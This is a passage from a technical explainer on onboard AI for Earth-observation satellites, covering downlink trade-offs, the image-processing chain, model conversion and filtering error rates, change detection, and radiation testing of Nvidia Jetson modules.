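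Processing in orbit reduced the median delay from 22 minutes with raw scenes to 14 minutes, and raised the share of results that arrived within 15 minutes from 39% to 52%. The gain was fairly small for a hundredfold cut in data because the results still had to wait for a ground station, as they would after processing on the imaging satellite itself.

The gain was much larger for users in orbit, such as a second satellite that takes a closer look at what the first one found. These users got their results in about two seconds. Processing in orbit also mattered more when the satellites took 1,600 scenes a day, because the passes were then too short to download all the raw data.

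### Alternatives to onboard processing

In their influential 2020 paper *Orbital Edge Computing*, Denby and Lucia argued against relying on more ground stations. They assumed that each satellite sent 15 GB per orbit at 200 Mbit/s, which took a full ten-minute session. A constellation of 1,000 satellites would then need 112 ideally placed stations. If onboard software picked out the 0.75 GB worth keeping, each session would take 30 seconds and six stations would be enough.

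Radios have since become much faster. At Planet's 1.8 Gbit/s, sending 15 GB takes 67 seconds, and by the same reasoning about a dozen stations would be enough without onboard filtering. Like the original estimate, this ignores the time an antenna needs to switch between satellites. Denby and Lucia also reported that data from existing systems took 5.5 hours to reach customers. A second station near the opposite pole roughly halves the longest wait for a satellite in polar orbit, to about 45 minutes. Renting more antennas has become easier too. KSAT, a Norwegian ground station company, is adding AWS's stations to its own offering (KSAT, 2025). For an operator whose customers can wait an hour or more, extra stations may well be simpler than an AI computer on every satellite.

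A laser link to the ground can carry far more data than a radio link. Hu and colleagues cite demonstrations at 100 to 200 Gbit/s from low Earth orbit. At 100 Gbit/s, the example satellite could send all its uncompressed data in 38 seconds, but sustained rates are much lower because of weather, pointing and scheduling. Lasers would remove much of the need to discard images on board. They suit large volumes of non-urgent data better than emergencies, because clouds over the ground station can block the beam.

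**Relay satellites.** A relay adds capacity, and it also shortens the wait because it can take data from the imaging satellite while no ground station is in view. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, a geostationary laser relay at 1.8 Gbit/s carried every raw scene and still delivered results faster than processing in orbit did, with 87% arriving within 15 minutes. However, the simulated relay served only eight satellites, and Hu and colleagues expect that one shared with other missions would soon run out of capacity.

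Wu and Zhou studied whether Starlink could relay data from imaging satellites to the ground. They measured Starlink's performance for about six months with 13 dishes on the ground, then simulated imaging satellites as additional users of the network. Each satellite had 500 GB to send per day. The relay delivered 314 GB, 3.4 times as much as waiting for ground stations, and cut the median backlog from 408 GB to 186 GB.

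The comparison probably overstates the relay's advantage. It implies that ground stations alone would collect only about 92 GB a day from each satellite, but Planet, whose satellites Wu and Zhou used in the simulation, had reported 500 GB in 2021. The connection would also be harder to maintain than on the ground. An imaging satellite that always chose the nearest Starlink satellite would have to switch every 25 seconds on average, so Wu and Zhou choose Starlink satellites by relative speed as well as distance.

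Planet is testing relay radios on its Pelican satellites, and Kepler is building a relay network in orbit. A relay terminal shares the satellite's power budget with an AI computer. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a link between satellites drew up to 18 W while transmitting, which is within the normal power range of an Orin NX.

Better compression lets satellites send down more of their data. Sentinel-2 compresses its images with a dedicated chip, without a GPU. Earth+, a newer method, compresses images further by having ground stations send older images up to the satellite, which uses them as a reference to compress new ones. This works best where little has changed. Other methods use neural networks. *FOOL* (2024), for example, compresses images on board into a compact set of features. Such a method can remove the need to detect objects on board, but the satellite still needs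 a processor that can run the network.

Compression also preserves most of the image, which matters if someone later wants to analyze it for another purpose. Sending only detections reduces the data further. *SpaceRipple* (2026) calculates that replacing images with the outlines, labels and confidence scores of detected objects cuts the data by 98%. If the satellite then deletes the image, nobody on the ground can check what the model missed.

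The advantage of onboard AI is clearest when a satellite has a slow link that is nearly always available. At 1 Mbit/s, a raw 2 GB scene takes almost four and a half hours to send, while the 20 MB result takes less than three minutes. A detection message of 192 bytes, the default in *SpaceRipple*, takes a fraction of a second. Even a satellite that can eventually send down everything it records could use a modest relay radio to send a fire warning immediately, then send the image at the next ground station.

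The onboard computer must still keep up with the camera. Denby, Lucia and colleagues (2023) warned in *Kodan* that filtering data in orbit can move the bottleneck from the radio to the processor. Hu and colleagues based their workloads on tests with a Jetson AGX Orin, and their figures imply that the module needs about 3 seconds per scene to detect ships and 51 seconds to map a wildfire. At 400 scenes a day, a new scene arrives about every 140 seconds while the satellite is in sunlight, so one module could do either job. At 1,600 scenes a day, one arrives every 35 seconds, and the module would fall behind on the wildfire maps until the satellite passed into darkness.

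## How an image is processed on board

The hypothetical satellite from the data budget can photograph a 20 km by 20 km stretch of coast in just under three seconds. The scene has 400 million pixels and takes up 2.4 GB. To send down less than that, the onboard computer has to identify which parts of the scene matter, and any useful data it discards by mistake can be lost permanently.

### From raw counts to a decision

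Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, describe a chain of steps from the camera to the downlink. For the coastal scene, with ships as the target, the chain would run roughly as follows:

1. The camera delivers raw counts, one number per pixel and color band for the amount of light that reached the sensor.
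2. Calibration software subtracts the signal that each sensor element produces in the dark and evens out differences in sensitivity. It may also sharpen the image.
3. Geolocation software estimates where the image lies on the map from the satellite's position and pointing. It leaves out orthorectification, the correction for terrain and viewing angle that gives each pixel an exact map position.
4. A tiler cuts the scene into about 400 tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, because the whole scene is too large for the model to process at once.
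5. The model examines each tile and returns a box, a ship type and a confidence score for every likely ship.
6. A mosaicer converts positions within tiles into positions within the scene and merges the results.
7. A selection rule decides what happens to each tile. The satellite can send a short alert with coordinates, a small picture of the ship or the whole tile in compressed form, or it can delete the tile.

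In the building damage study by Goudemant and colleagues, the basic network took 25.6 milliseconds to process a tile of this size on an AGX Orin limited to 30 W. At that speed, 400 tiles take about 10 seconds.

Some satellites skip processing steps. CogniSAT-6, which has an AI computer from Ubotica, runs its ship-detection model directly on raw images to save time. Its operators also simplify geolocation, according to *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026). They calculate in advance how pixels will correspond to latitude and longitude and upload the coefficients, so the satellite only has to interpolate.

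### Radar

Radar data needs more processing before a model can look for ships. The satellite sends out thousands of pulses as it flies past an area, and each point on the ground contributes to the echoes of many of them. Software must combine these echoes into an image, a technique called synthetic aperture radar (SAR).

The most exact method is backprojection. For every pixel and every pulse, the software calculates how long an echo from that spot should have taken, looks up the recorded signal at that moment, corrects its phase (its position in the wave cycle), and adds it to the pixel. *FastSAR* (Singerman and Braun, 2026) describes a 108-million-pixel radar image of the Panama Canal made from 15,186 pulses. Backprojection at this size takes 1.6 trillion lookups, which require about 90 trillion arithmetic operations. This took about 11 seconds on an Nvidia L4, a data center GPU. A version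 that first merges neighboring pulses took 3 seconds and was still accurate enough to measure ground movements of about a millimeter.

Range–Doppler processing needs less computation. It uses a chain of Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. *Bandwidth, Not FLOPS* (2026) reports that processing a scene of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels takes 8 to 9 milliseconds on Apple's M6 chip. Moving data to and from memory at 150 GB/s takes at least 7.2 milliseconds of that. The AGX Orin's faster memory would move the same data in about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic may take longer than that, and real scenes are larger and need more corrections, but the estimate suggests that a Jetson could form radar images in orbit.

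It may also be possible to analyze radar data without first forming an image. In *Lightweight CNNs for Embedded SAR Ship Target Detection and Classification*, Kresse, Pilikos and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find ships directly in unfocused echoes from Sentinel-1. They concluded that one network was suitable for onboard use on an FPGA.

### How a model gets to the satellite

Developers train the model on the ground, then export it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that many AI programs can read. Nvidia's TensorRT software turns the ONNX file into a version optimized for a particular GPU. It merges layers so that the GPU reads and writes less data, picks the fastest way to compute each layer, and can store numbers with fewer bits. Sewtz and Lampariello plan to use this process for their Jetson missions.

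Suppose the values in one layer range from −2 to 2. An 8-bit format can divide this range into 254 steps of about 0.0157. The value 0.73 is closest to step 46, so the computer stores 46, which stands for 0.724. Developers run sample images through the model to find a suitable range for each layer.

These rounding errors often matter little. The basic building damage network lost 0.31 points on the Jetson at 8 bits and ran about 13% faster than at 16 bits. The ship detector, which ran on AMD's Versal chip, lost more. Its recall, the share of real ships it found, fell from 84% to 76%. The 8-bit version gave most ships lower confidence scores, so more fell below the 0.30 threshold for reporting a detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovered most of the missed ships but caused more false alarms. Developers should therefore choose the threshold again after conversion.

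Conversion can also introduce bugs, such as the one that made the building damage network less accurate on the Jetson. Goudemant and colleagues suspect that the original software and TensorRT use different conventions for resampling an image, which would shift the data by a fraction of a cell. Such a bug does not cause a crash, so engineers have to find it by running the same images through both versions and comparing the results, preferably on a copy of the flight hardware. The CogniSAT-6 team tested its models on a "flatsat", a working set of the satellite's electronics on the ground, before uploading them, according to *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications with Spectral Analysis Algorithms* (2025).

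**Upload.** Sending data to a satellite can be very slow. Ortiz del Castillo, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence*, expected to send only 100 to 200 KB a day to SpIRIT, an Australian nanosatellite with an older Jetson Nano. At 200 KB a day, a 73 MB model would take a year to upload.

Du, Del Prete and colleagues (2025) made the 73 MB model, described in *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model*, by training a small network to imitate a 1.2 GB model for satellite images. The smaller model performed about as well on five tasks, including cloud and flood detection. Storing its numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halved its size and lowered its accuracy at sorting cloudy tiles from 97.2% to 97.1%. Operators can load the main network before launch and later upload only a small "head", the final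 layers for a new task.

A model that works on one satellite's images may fail on another's. Du and colleagues trained their cloud classifier on images from Sentinel-2, whose pixels are 10 to 20 m wide, then tested it on images from the Australian satellite Kanyini, whose pixels are 75 m wide. It classified only about 40% of the tiles correctly. Retraining the classifier's head on Kanyini images raised its accuracy to 97%.

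The paper attributes the failure mainly to pixel size. Textures that a network learned to recognize at 10 m per pixel blur together at 75 m. The two cameras also differ in color response, calibration and noise, so the same cloud or field produces different pixel values. The effect depends on the task. Flood detection improved slightly on the new camera without retraining.

Retraining needs labeled images from the new camera, which are scarce just after launch. Du and colleagues still got strong results with a quarter of their labels. The SpIRIT team, which could not download full images, planned to work out labels on the ground from other satellites' observations of the same place at the same time. The team would then send up only the labels, and the satellite would use them to adjust its own model.

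**Test and rollback.** A new model can first run in "shadow" mode, processing live images without controlling what the satellite keeps. The operator compares its results with the old model's before switching, and keeps the old version on board. Sewtz and Lampariello plan to give each model a version number and run it in a monitored sandbox, isolated from the rest of the software. If the model stops working, the system restarts the task, then its container, and finally the whole computer. If radiation has corrupted the stored files, the supervising processor can restore them from protected memory.

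### How much a filter saves

The saving depends on how many tiles contain a target, on the model's recall, and on its false alarm rate, the share of empty tiles that it wrongly selects:

share of tiles sent = (share with a target × recall) + (share without × false alarm rate)

If 5% of tiles have a target, recall is 90% and the false alarm rate is 2%, the satellite sends 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4% of its tiles. This reduces the data about 16-fold, but the satellite misses one target in ten.

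| Tiles with a target | Recall | False alarm rate | Tiles sent | Reduction | Sent tiles that have a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 6.4% | 16-fold | 70% |
| 5% | 97% | 10% | 14.4% | 7-fold | 34% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 2.1% | 48-fold | 4% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 530-fold | 47% |

The second row uses a lower confidence threshold, which misses fewer targets but saves less. The last two rows cover rare targets, such as ships on the open ocean. In the third row, nearly everything the satellite sends is a false alarm, and reducing the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% cuts what it sends by a further factor of 11.

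### Clouds

The cloud filter on Φ-sat-1 was a network called CloudScout, according to *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026). *Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) reports an accuracy of 92% for CloudScout. Cloud filters have since become one of the most common uses of onboard AI and can reduce the number of images sent by up to about 67%, according to *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025).

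A cloudy image can still contain clear ground. *Clear-Weighted Bit Allocation for Satellite Downlinks* (Furutanpey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of it is lost to filters that delete cloudy images. The study ran one cloud detector on Sentinel-2 images and tested two rules from earlier systems, which delete an image if the detector marks more than 70% or more than 50% of it as cloud. On images similar to those used in training, the 70% rule deleted 5% of all clear pixels and the 50% rule deleted 10%. On a second set, labeled by experts, they deleted 21% and 29%.

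Most of the loss on the second set came from images that the detector wrongly classified as too cloudy, so a better detector would lose less. But even a perfect detector would delete the clear gaps in images that are mostly cloud.

Furutanpey and colleagues propose keeping every image but using fewer bytes for clouds. They trained a compression network to reproduce clear ground accurately and clouds only roughly. At the same quality on clear ground, it used 39% fewer bytes than the same network without this training and 62% fewer than JPEG 2000. Clouds come out blurrier, which would make the images less useful to meteorologists.

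This method was also faster than filtering. On a Jetson Orin Nano at 15 W, compressing a 256-by-256-pixel tile took 19.6 milliseconds, while the cloud detector alone took 36.9. A smaller detector could make filtering the faster method.

### Objects

Goudemant and colleagues studied how the choice of what to send affects data volume and the number of missed ships. They used 68 satellite scenes of harbors, canals and busy coasts, with pixels 30 to 70 cm wide. They measured the detector's error rates on test tiles, then applied them to whole scenes. The table gives their estimates for an average scene of 1.3 GB at the low threshold of 0.10.

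| What the satellite sends | Data | Share of the scene | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, type and score only | 4 KB | 0.0003% | 17% |
| A small picture of each detected ship | 37 MB | 2.8% | 17% |
| Every tile with a detection | 374 MB | 28.7% | 2% |
| Whole scene, with everything except detected ships compressed 20-fold | 100 MB | 7.7% | None |

Sending whole tiles loses few ships because ships in a harbor are close together, so if the model misses one, it usually finds another in the same tile. On the open ocean, where a tile rarely has more than one ship, this advantage would mostly disappear. Sending tiles reduces the amount of image data sent only 3.5-fold because 24% of tiles contain a ship and about a fifth of the tiles sent are false alarms.

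The last option looks best, since it needs much less data than sending tiles and deletes nothing. However, Goudemant and colleagues assumed the 20-fold compression without testing it. A small ship that the detector missed might be unrecognizable after that compression.

The Versal board processed an average scene in 5.6 seconds and used about 170 joules. Most of that energy went to the board's idle power of 26.6 W. Detection added only 3.8 W, so finishing quickly and then switching the board off would save energy here too.

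### Changes between images

The building damage study is an example of change detection. The ground station sends the satellite a compressed description of the area as it was before the disaster. This description takes 57 KB per tile, compared with 3.15 MB for the original image. For an area of 100 km², about the size of Paris, it takes less than 10 MB instead of 450 MB.

The results are useful for deciding where to look first, but hardly accurate enough to replace the image. The best version, measured before conversion, had a precision (the share of detections that were correct) of 61.5% and a recall of 57.3%. The basic version drew 12.5 W on the Jetson and used about 0.3 joules per tile.

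Castro Traba and colleagues tested change detection in orbit on CogniSAT-6. The satellite photographed a port twice, usually two or three days apart, and its model listed the position and size of each ship at least 60 m long. Software then paired ships across the two lists to minimize the total difference in position and size, and discarded pairs that did not fit the overall shift between the images. Ships with a match had probably stayed at anchor, so the satellite sent down data on only the unmatched ships, using a radio link to another satellite. This reduced gigabytes of images to a few bytes per ship.

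The team ran the matching in orbit on three pairs of images and on the ground on seven more. Precision and recall were above 80% for all but one pair. The team counted a match as correct if the two ships had similar sizes and positions, even if they were different ships, so a port would look unchanged if one tanker had replaced another of the same size. When the team checked identities against the ships' radio transponders, precision fell to 33% for some pairs.

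Geolocation was the main source of error. For one pair of images of Port Said, Egypt, the software miscalculated the area the two images shared, and precision and recall were both zero until the team removed that step.

*Compress-Align-Detect* (Inzerillo, Valsesia et al., 2025) addresses the problem with a network that compresses old images for storage, aligns the new one with them and finds the changes, all without orthorectification. The network is slow, though, processing only 0.7 million pixels per second on a 15 W accelerator.

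### Compression against earlier images

If little has changed since the last visit, a satellite could subtract the old image from the new one and send only the difference. The difference should be zero almost everywhere, but *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* points out that camera noise and varying conditions leave small nonzero values in nearly every pixel.

Suppose each 12-bit value in an image has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4. Recording this noise exactly takes about 4.05 bits per value. Subtracting two such images combines their noise, which then takes 4.55 bits. Even if nothing on the ground has changed, lossless compression of the difference can therefore shrink the image by a factor of at most 2.6, which is no better than the ordinary, slightly lossy compression on Sentinel-2.

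To save more, software has to treat small differences as zero. The method in *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing* detects noise in one color layer and uses the result to correct the others, which tend to vary with it. Any such method may also remove faint real changes, such as the first signs of drought in a field. It also needs a full earlier image on board, because the compact descriptions from the building damage study are enough to find damage but are not designed for reconstructing the image.

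### Cueing another satellite

Cueing means pointing a second satellite at something the first one has found. If the second satellite follows 700 km behind the first, at 7 km/s over the ground, it arrives 100 seconds later. If processing the scene takes 10 seconds and delivering the message about 2, as in the simulation by Hu and colleagues, the second satellite has nearly 90 seconds to turn its camera. A ship moving at 10 m/s would have traveled 1 km by the time the second satellite arrives. If the first satellite had to wait for a ground station, the second would usually have passed the target before the order arrived.

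False alarms do more harm in cueing than in filtering, because each one wastes an observation. Three in ten cues would be wrong in the first row of the filter table, and nearly all would be wrong in the third.

Castro Traba and colleagues describe cueing as the next step for their system, so their test does not show that cueing works. An older NASA satellite, Earth Observing-One, changed its own observation schedule in response to its earlier observations, but that involved only one spacecraft.

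### Keeping up with the camera, and routing data

The example satellite captures about 80 billion pixels per 95-minute orbit. The table lists the estimated time each system would need to process them all, based on its published speed.

| Task | Hardware | Million pixels per second | Time for one orbit's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship detection (Goudemant and colleagues) | Versal board, 30 W | 61 | 22 minutes |
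| Building damage, basic version (Goudemant and colleagues) | AGX Orin, 30 W limit | 41 | 32 minutes |
| Cloud-aware compression (Furutanpey and colleagues) | AGX Orin, maximum power mode | 11 | 2 hours |
| Cloud-aware compression (Furutanpey and colleagues) | Orin Nano, 15 W | 3.3 | 6.6 hours |
| Change detection with alignment (Inzerillo and colleagues) | 15 W accelerator | 0.7 | 32 hours |

Only the two detectors would finish within an orbit. An operator could use the slower methods on selected areas, or let several tasks share one network, as *EarthSight* (2025) proposes. In that system, the ground station ranks images by priority, and each satellite adjusts its analysis to its available power.

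A satellite could also pass images to other satellites with spare computing power. *Edge Intelligence for Satellite-based Earth Observation* (2026) models such a network. It could handle at most 63 images per second when all images were sent directly to the ground, 460 with a Jetson Orin Nano on the processing satellites, and 820 with an AGX Orin. Under heavy load, the AGX Orin also used less than a fifth as much energy per observation as the smaller Orin Nano, so choosing the smaller module to save power may increase energy use.

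Passing images to other satellites makes sense only if the links between them are fast enough. *StarMind* (2026) compares processing radar data on the ground, on the satellite that collected it, and across several satellites. The fastest option depends on the speed of the links, the wait for a ground station, the amount of raw data, and how much smaller the finished product is.

### Deleted images

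Once a satellite deletes an image, nobody can recheck it with a better model or add it to an archive. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that deletion also hides the filter's own mistakes. If the filter starts to miss a new kind of damage, the images that would reveal the problem never reach the ground.

The operator can have the satellite send a random sample of the tiles that the filter rejects. In the first case in the filter table, 10,000 tiles include 500 with a target. The satellite sends 640 tiles and rejects 9,360, of which 50 have a target. Sending 1% of the rejected tiles adds about 15% to the data sent. After 500 scenes, which the example satellite takes in two and a half orbits, the sample would include about ten missed targets among nearly 1,900 tiles. That is enough to notice a serious fault, but someone would have to examine all the sampled tiles.

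Geng and colleagues tested a more selective approach in a simulation. Their satellite had 577 images from a California wildfire, 130 of which showed badly damaged or destroyed buildings, and could send only 58. The researchers ordered the images so that the filter's ranking got steadily worse. The filter alone delivered 32 of the images showing this damage. Reserving a fixed share of the downlink for random samples to check the filter reduced this to 28. Their system, which increased the sampling when it detected signs of trouble, delivered 40. The order of the images was artificial, so the advantage might be smaller if a filter deteriorated naturally.

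The simulation also shows how hard it is to judge a replacement model from images that the satellite has selected. Both new models ranked the downloaded images less accurately than the old model did, but did better on a separate test. The system rejected the first new model, although it was slightly better than the old one, and accepted the second only after the whole downlink budget had been used up.

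Storing the raw data and sending it later answers the objection most completely. CogniSAT-6's operators planned to do this in their demonstrations, sending a summary immediately through another satellite and the full data afterward. Onboard AI then changes the order in which data arrives without reducing the total.

This works for a satellite like Sentinel-2, but the example satellite with one ground station cannot clear its backlog of images. Even with ordinary compression, unsent images would fill a 1 TB recorder in about 15 hours. Anyone on the ground who wanted to recheck an image would have to request it before the satellite overwrote it.

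Thumbnails could help with that decision. SpIRIT's operators used 2 KB previews to judge which images were worth downloading. Previews of that size for all 400 tiles in the coastal scene would total 0.8 MB, compared with 2.4 GB for the scene itself. They would probably show if the filter had mistaken snow for cloud, but not if it had missed a small boat.

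## Radiation, and what "radiation approved" can mean

In orbit, fast particles can crash a computer, flip bits in its memory or gradually wear out its transistors, making any cloud filter or ship detector that runs on it less reliable. "Thor is radiation approved and we're in satellites," Huang said in his March keynote, according to Nvidia's transcript (2026).

He made two separate claims. "We're in satellites" is about Nvidia, and there is no reason to doubt it, because its AI hardware has been in orbit since 2018. It does not mean Thor was in orbit. In December, according to Nvidia, Planet was still planning to use Jetson Thor, on a later series of satellites called Owl.

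Huang said "Thor is radiation approved," but he did not say whether he meant IGX Thor or Jetson Thor, or who had approved it, after which tests and for what orbit. Nvidia's press release of the same day never mentions radiation.

### How radiation harms a computer

Most of the harmful particles in low Earth orbit are protons and electrons trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. They come closest to the ground in a region called the South Atlantic Anomaly, where a satellite receives much of its radiation. Solar storms and cosmic rays add more. According to *Qualification pathways for Photonic Integrated Circuits in Astrophotonic Space Missions* (2026), about 99% of solar particles and 90% of cosmic rays are protons. The rest include heavy ions such as iron nuclei, which are rare but do far more harm per hit.

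Total ionizing dose (TID) is the radiation a part absorbs over its life. Each particle that passes through a chip knocks electrons loose, and some of the positive charge left behind gets trapped in the transistors' insulating layers and builds up over months. This charge changes the voltage at which a transistor switches and lets current leak through when the transistor should be off. Eventually, a voltage regulator may drift out of range, or the computer may fail to start. Dose is measured in rads. One rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram of material, and 1,000 rad make a krad.

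A single event effect (SEE) is a fault caused by one particle, and it can happen on the first day in orbit. The mildest is a flipped bit. In an image, a flipped bit makes one pixel wrong, but in the weights of a neural network it may make every result slightly off until the computer reloads the weights.

A bit flip in a control circuit or in the operating system can crash the computer. Radiation engineers call this a single event functional interrupt (SEFI), and recovering from it takes a restart or a full power cycle. *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation* (2025) traces 133 such failures on commercial chips to find where protons crash Linux, which Jetson modules also run.

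The most dangerous single-event effect for a commercial chip is usually latch-up. Neighboring regions of silicon can form an unintended switch between the power supply and ground. A particle can turn this switch on, and it stays on until the power is cut. The current may burn out the chip before then.

### How testers measure the effects

Testers measure the effects of total dose by putting the electronics near cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that emits gamma rays. A few minutes there can deliver a larger dose than a decade in a mild orbit. Testers learn almost nothing about single events from gamma rays, so they need a particle accelerator for those.

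Testers usually choose protons of about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) because these pass through a complete module, including its heat spreader. A proton at this energy frees too few electrons to flip most memory cells directly. But occasionally it strikes an atomic nucleus in the chip, and the fragments release much more charge.

Heavy ions release that charge directly. Their linear energy transfer (LET) is the energy they lose per unit of distance divided by the material's density, usually given in MeV·cm²/mg. An ion with an LET of 1 frees about 65,000 electrons per micrometer of silicon, while a 200 MeV proton frees fewer than 300. The fragments from proton collisions reach an LET of about 15, so a proton test can't show what happens at higher values. Only a heavy-ion test can rule out latch-up there.

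Ion beams often cannot get through a chip's packaging. The team behind the small satellite AcubeSAT had a European Space Agency (ESA) laboratory remove part of the packaging from several chips before ion testing, according to *The On-Board Computer of the AcubeSAT Mission* (2025). Removing packaging is difficult on a crowded module that also has to stay cool and keep running.

The result of a beam test is a cross-section, which works like the size of a target:

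cross-section = number of events ÷ particles per cm²

expected events in orbit = cross-section × particles per cm² over the mission

In one NASA run, a Jetson crashed after 2.59 billion protons per square centimeter. One crash divided by that exposure gives a cross-section of 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm², and a smaller cross-section means fewer events for the same exposure. If a test produces no events, the cross-section could still be as high as about three divided by the number of particles per square centimeter, at 95% confidence. A "no latch-up" result is therefore stronger evidence when the test used more particles per square centimeter.

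### Hardened, tolerant, qualified and approved

Radiation-hardened chips are designed or manufactured to resist radiation, and are typically rated at 100 krad or more. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives two examples from SpaceX's Starlink satellites, a hardened microcontroller and a hardened version of AMD's Versal. It also argues that hardening is too expensive for AI computing in orbit, because hardened chips are slower and several manufacturing generations behind.

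"Radiation-tolerant" usually means that a part can withstand a stated, lower level of radiation, even if it wasn't designed for space. Companies use the term loosely, so the stated level is more informative than the term itself. "Qualified" means that a part has passed a defined set of tests, which is also meaningful only with the name of the standard and the test level.

A common test method for total dose is Method 1019 of the US military standard MIL-STD-883. Texas Instruments' *TPS7H3024-SP Preliminary Total Ionizing Dose (TID)* (2025) describes its use on a space-grade chip. The company irradiated samples to the target dose, then measured all their electrical properties, and every sample stayed within its limits. European missions follow the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). For single events, NanoXplore, which makes FPGAs for space, refers to the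 test guidelines of a related European system for space components.

These standards describe how to test and what to report, but they do not define a general "radiation approved" grade. Instead, each mission's team decides whether to accept a part. In European projects, for instance, the customer uses a form to accept one component for one project. NASA has for decades accepted non-critical electronics for the International Space Station after a fairly light proton test, which would not be enough for a mission to the Moon. Huang may have meant this kind of approval, but he did not name the customer or the orbit.

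Users of commercial parts have to arrange such tests themselves. Researchers at the University of Würzburg, for example, exposed a Jetson Xavier NX to 10 krad of gamma rays and to protons to see whether it could fly on their nanosatellite (*Testing the NVIDIA Jetson Xavier NX Module for the SONATE-2 Nano Satellite*, 2022).

### Jetson TX1 and TX2

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center tested the first two modules in this line, the Jetson TX1 and TX2, at a proton therapy center in Boston. *Proton Testing of nVidia Jetson TX1* (Wyrwas, 2017) describes the October 2016 test as the first of that module. *Proton Testing of nVidia Jetson TX2* (Wyrwas, 2019) reports results for both modules. A TX2 ran matrix arithmetic and graphics simulations in the beam while a second computer, connected by a network cable, checked for errors.

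The TX2 crashed in every run and needed a power cycle each time, but an average run lasted for 1.84 billion protons per square centimeter, 14 times as many as an average TX1 run. Wyrwas's average cross-sections for the two modules differ by a factor of 61, but averaging the cross-sections of individual runs gives too much weight to the shortest ones.

One of the two TX2 modules failed permanently in its first run after about 60 rad, while the other survived about 680 rad. Since 60 rad is far too low to wear out a module, a single particle or a manufacturing defect is a more likely cause. Wyrwas was still investigating the failure at the time of the report.

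Later tests make latch-up in the main chip a less likely explanation. Loureiro Coelho, Fernandes Dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Radiation-Induced Effects on Embedded GPUs Executing Large Machine Learning Models*, report no latch-up in the TX2's chip when it was exposed to heavy ions with an LET of 37 at up to 80 °C. Heat makes latch-up easier to trigger, so the high temperature strengthens this result. Another component on the module may have failed in the NASA test.

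### Xavier and Orin

ESA and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center have published the broadest set of results on newer modules. *Mixed Software/Hardware-based Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Rodriguez-Ferrandez, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes three proton tests, a heavy-ion test and a dose test of 12 devices at up to 50 krad.

Orin did better than Xavier, the previous generation, on every measure except the unpowered dose limit, which was 50 krad for both, the highest dose tested. Powered Xavier devices reached their limit at 22 to 24 krad and powered Orin devices at 37 to 39 krad. Powered devices reach their limit at lower doses because the electric field in a running transistor separates the charges freed by radiation before they can recombine, so more charge stays in the insulation. A module that is off for most of each orbit may therefore last longer than its powered limit suggests.

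With 200 MeV protons, the cross-section for a crash was about 10⁻⁸ cm² for Xavier and 7 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² for Orin, more than a hundred times smaller. With heavy ions at an LET of 15, Orin's cross-section was only four times smaller. Xavier began to latch up at an LET of 15, though without permanent damage below 35.5. Orin did not latch up below an LET of 30, which is reassuring because iron ions reach just under 30 in silicon and heavier ions are far less common in cosmic rays.

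An earlier study from the same program, *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024), looked for the origin of crashes in the Orin NX. It used the error log built into the Arm processor cores, which records where the hardware detected a fault, to distinguish faults in the CPU from those in the GPU and in other components of the module. Earlier researchers could mostly see only that the computer had stopped.

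The team also published a paper on its heavy-ion test in 2025. According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight*, the researchers tested the Orin NX and Xavier NX at the GANIL accelerator in France. Orin's error correction repaired about 80% of the events, and a reboot cleared every latch-up. Futurum concludes that commercial GPUs are ready for long missions. That is generous, because about one event in five got past the error correction and the researchers said their tests were not yet exhaustive. Futurum used AI to help write the article and discloses that it does business with technology companies, including some it mentions.

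The US Air Force Research Laboratory found a lower dose limit for a larger Orin module. *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* (2023) reports initial results from exposing the AGX Orin to protons and cobalt-60, with a limit of 19 krad. Slater, Rutherford and colleagues tested the whole module because some vendors sell only complete boards. They expected the main chip to tolerate some radiation, but thought the regulators and memory around it were likely to be sensitive.

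Sewtz and Lampariello cite a later Air Force test in which the Orin NX tolerated more than 36 krad, which agrees well with the European result. The two modules use chips of the same generation, so the AGX Orin's lower limit probably comes from another component or from a difference in the test. The AGX Orin has built-in flash memory, which the Orin NX lacks, and flash is often sensitive to dose.

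Aitech's S-A2300 is a complete flight computer that contains an AGX Orin Industrial. On May 6, 2025, Aitech exposed the running computer to cobalt-60 under MIL-STD-883 (Oxford, 2025, *Radiation tolerant S-A2300 AI supercomputer completes LEO mission testing with successful results*). The test reached 10 krad at 2,815 rad per minute, so it took less than four minutes. The 20 krad figure comes from a simulation that includes shielding. The cobalt-60 test was a dose test, so it does not show how often the S-A2300 crashes.

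| Computer | Tested by | Dose result, powered | Protons per cm² for one crash (200 MeV) | Latch-up with heavy ions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson TX2 | NASA; Loureiro Coelho and colleagues | – | 1.8 billion | None at LET 37 |
| Xavier | ESA and Barcelona | Limit of 22–24 krad | 0.1 billion | From LET 15, not destructive below 35.5 |
| Orin | ESA and Barcelona | Limit of 37–39 krad | 14 billion | None below LET 30 |
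| AGX Orin | US Air Force | Limit of 19 krad | – | – |
| Orin NX | US Air Force | Above 36 krad | – | – |
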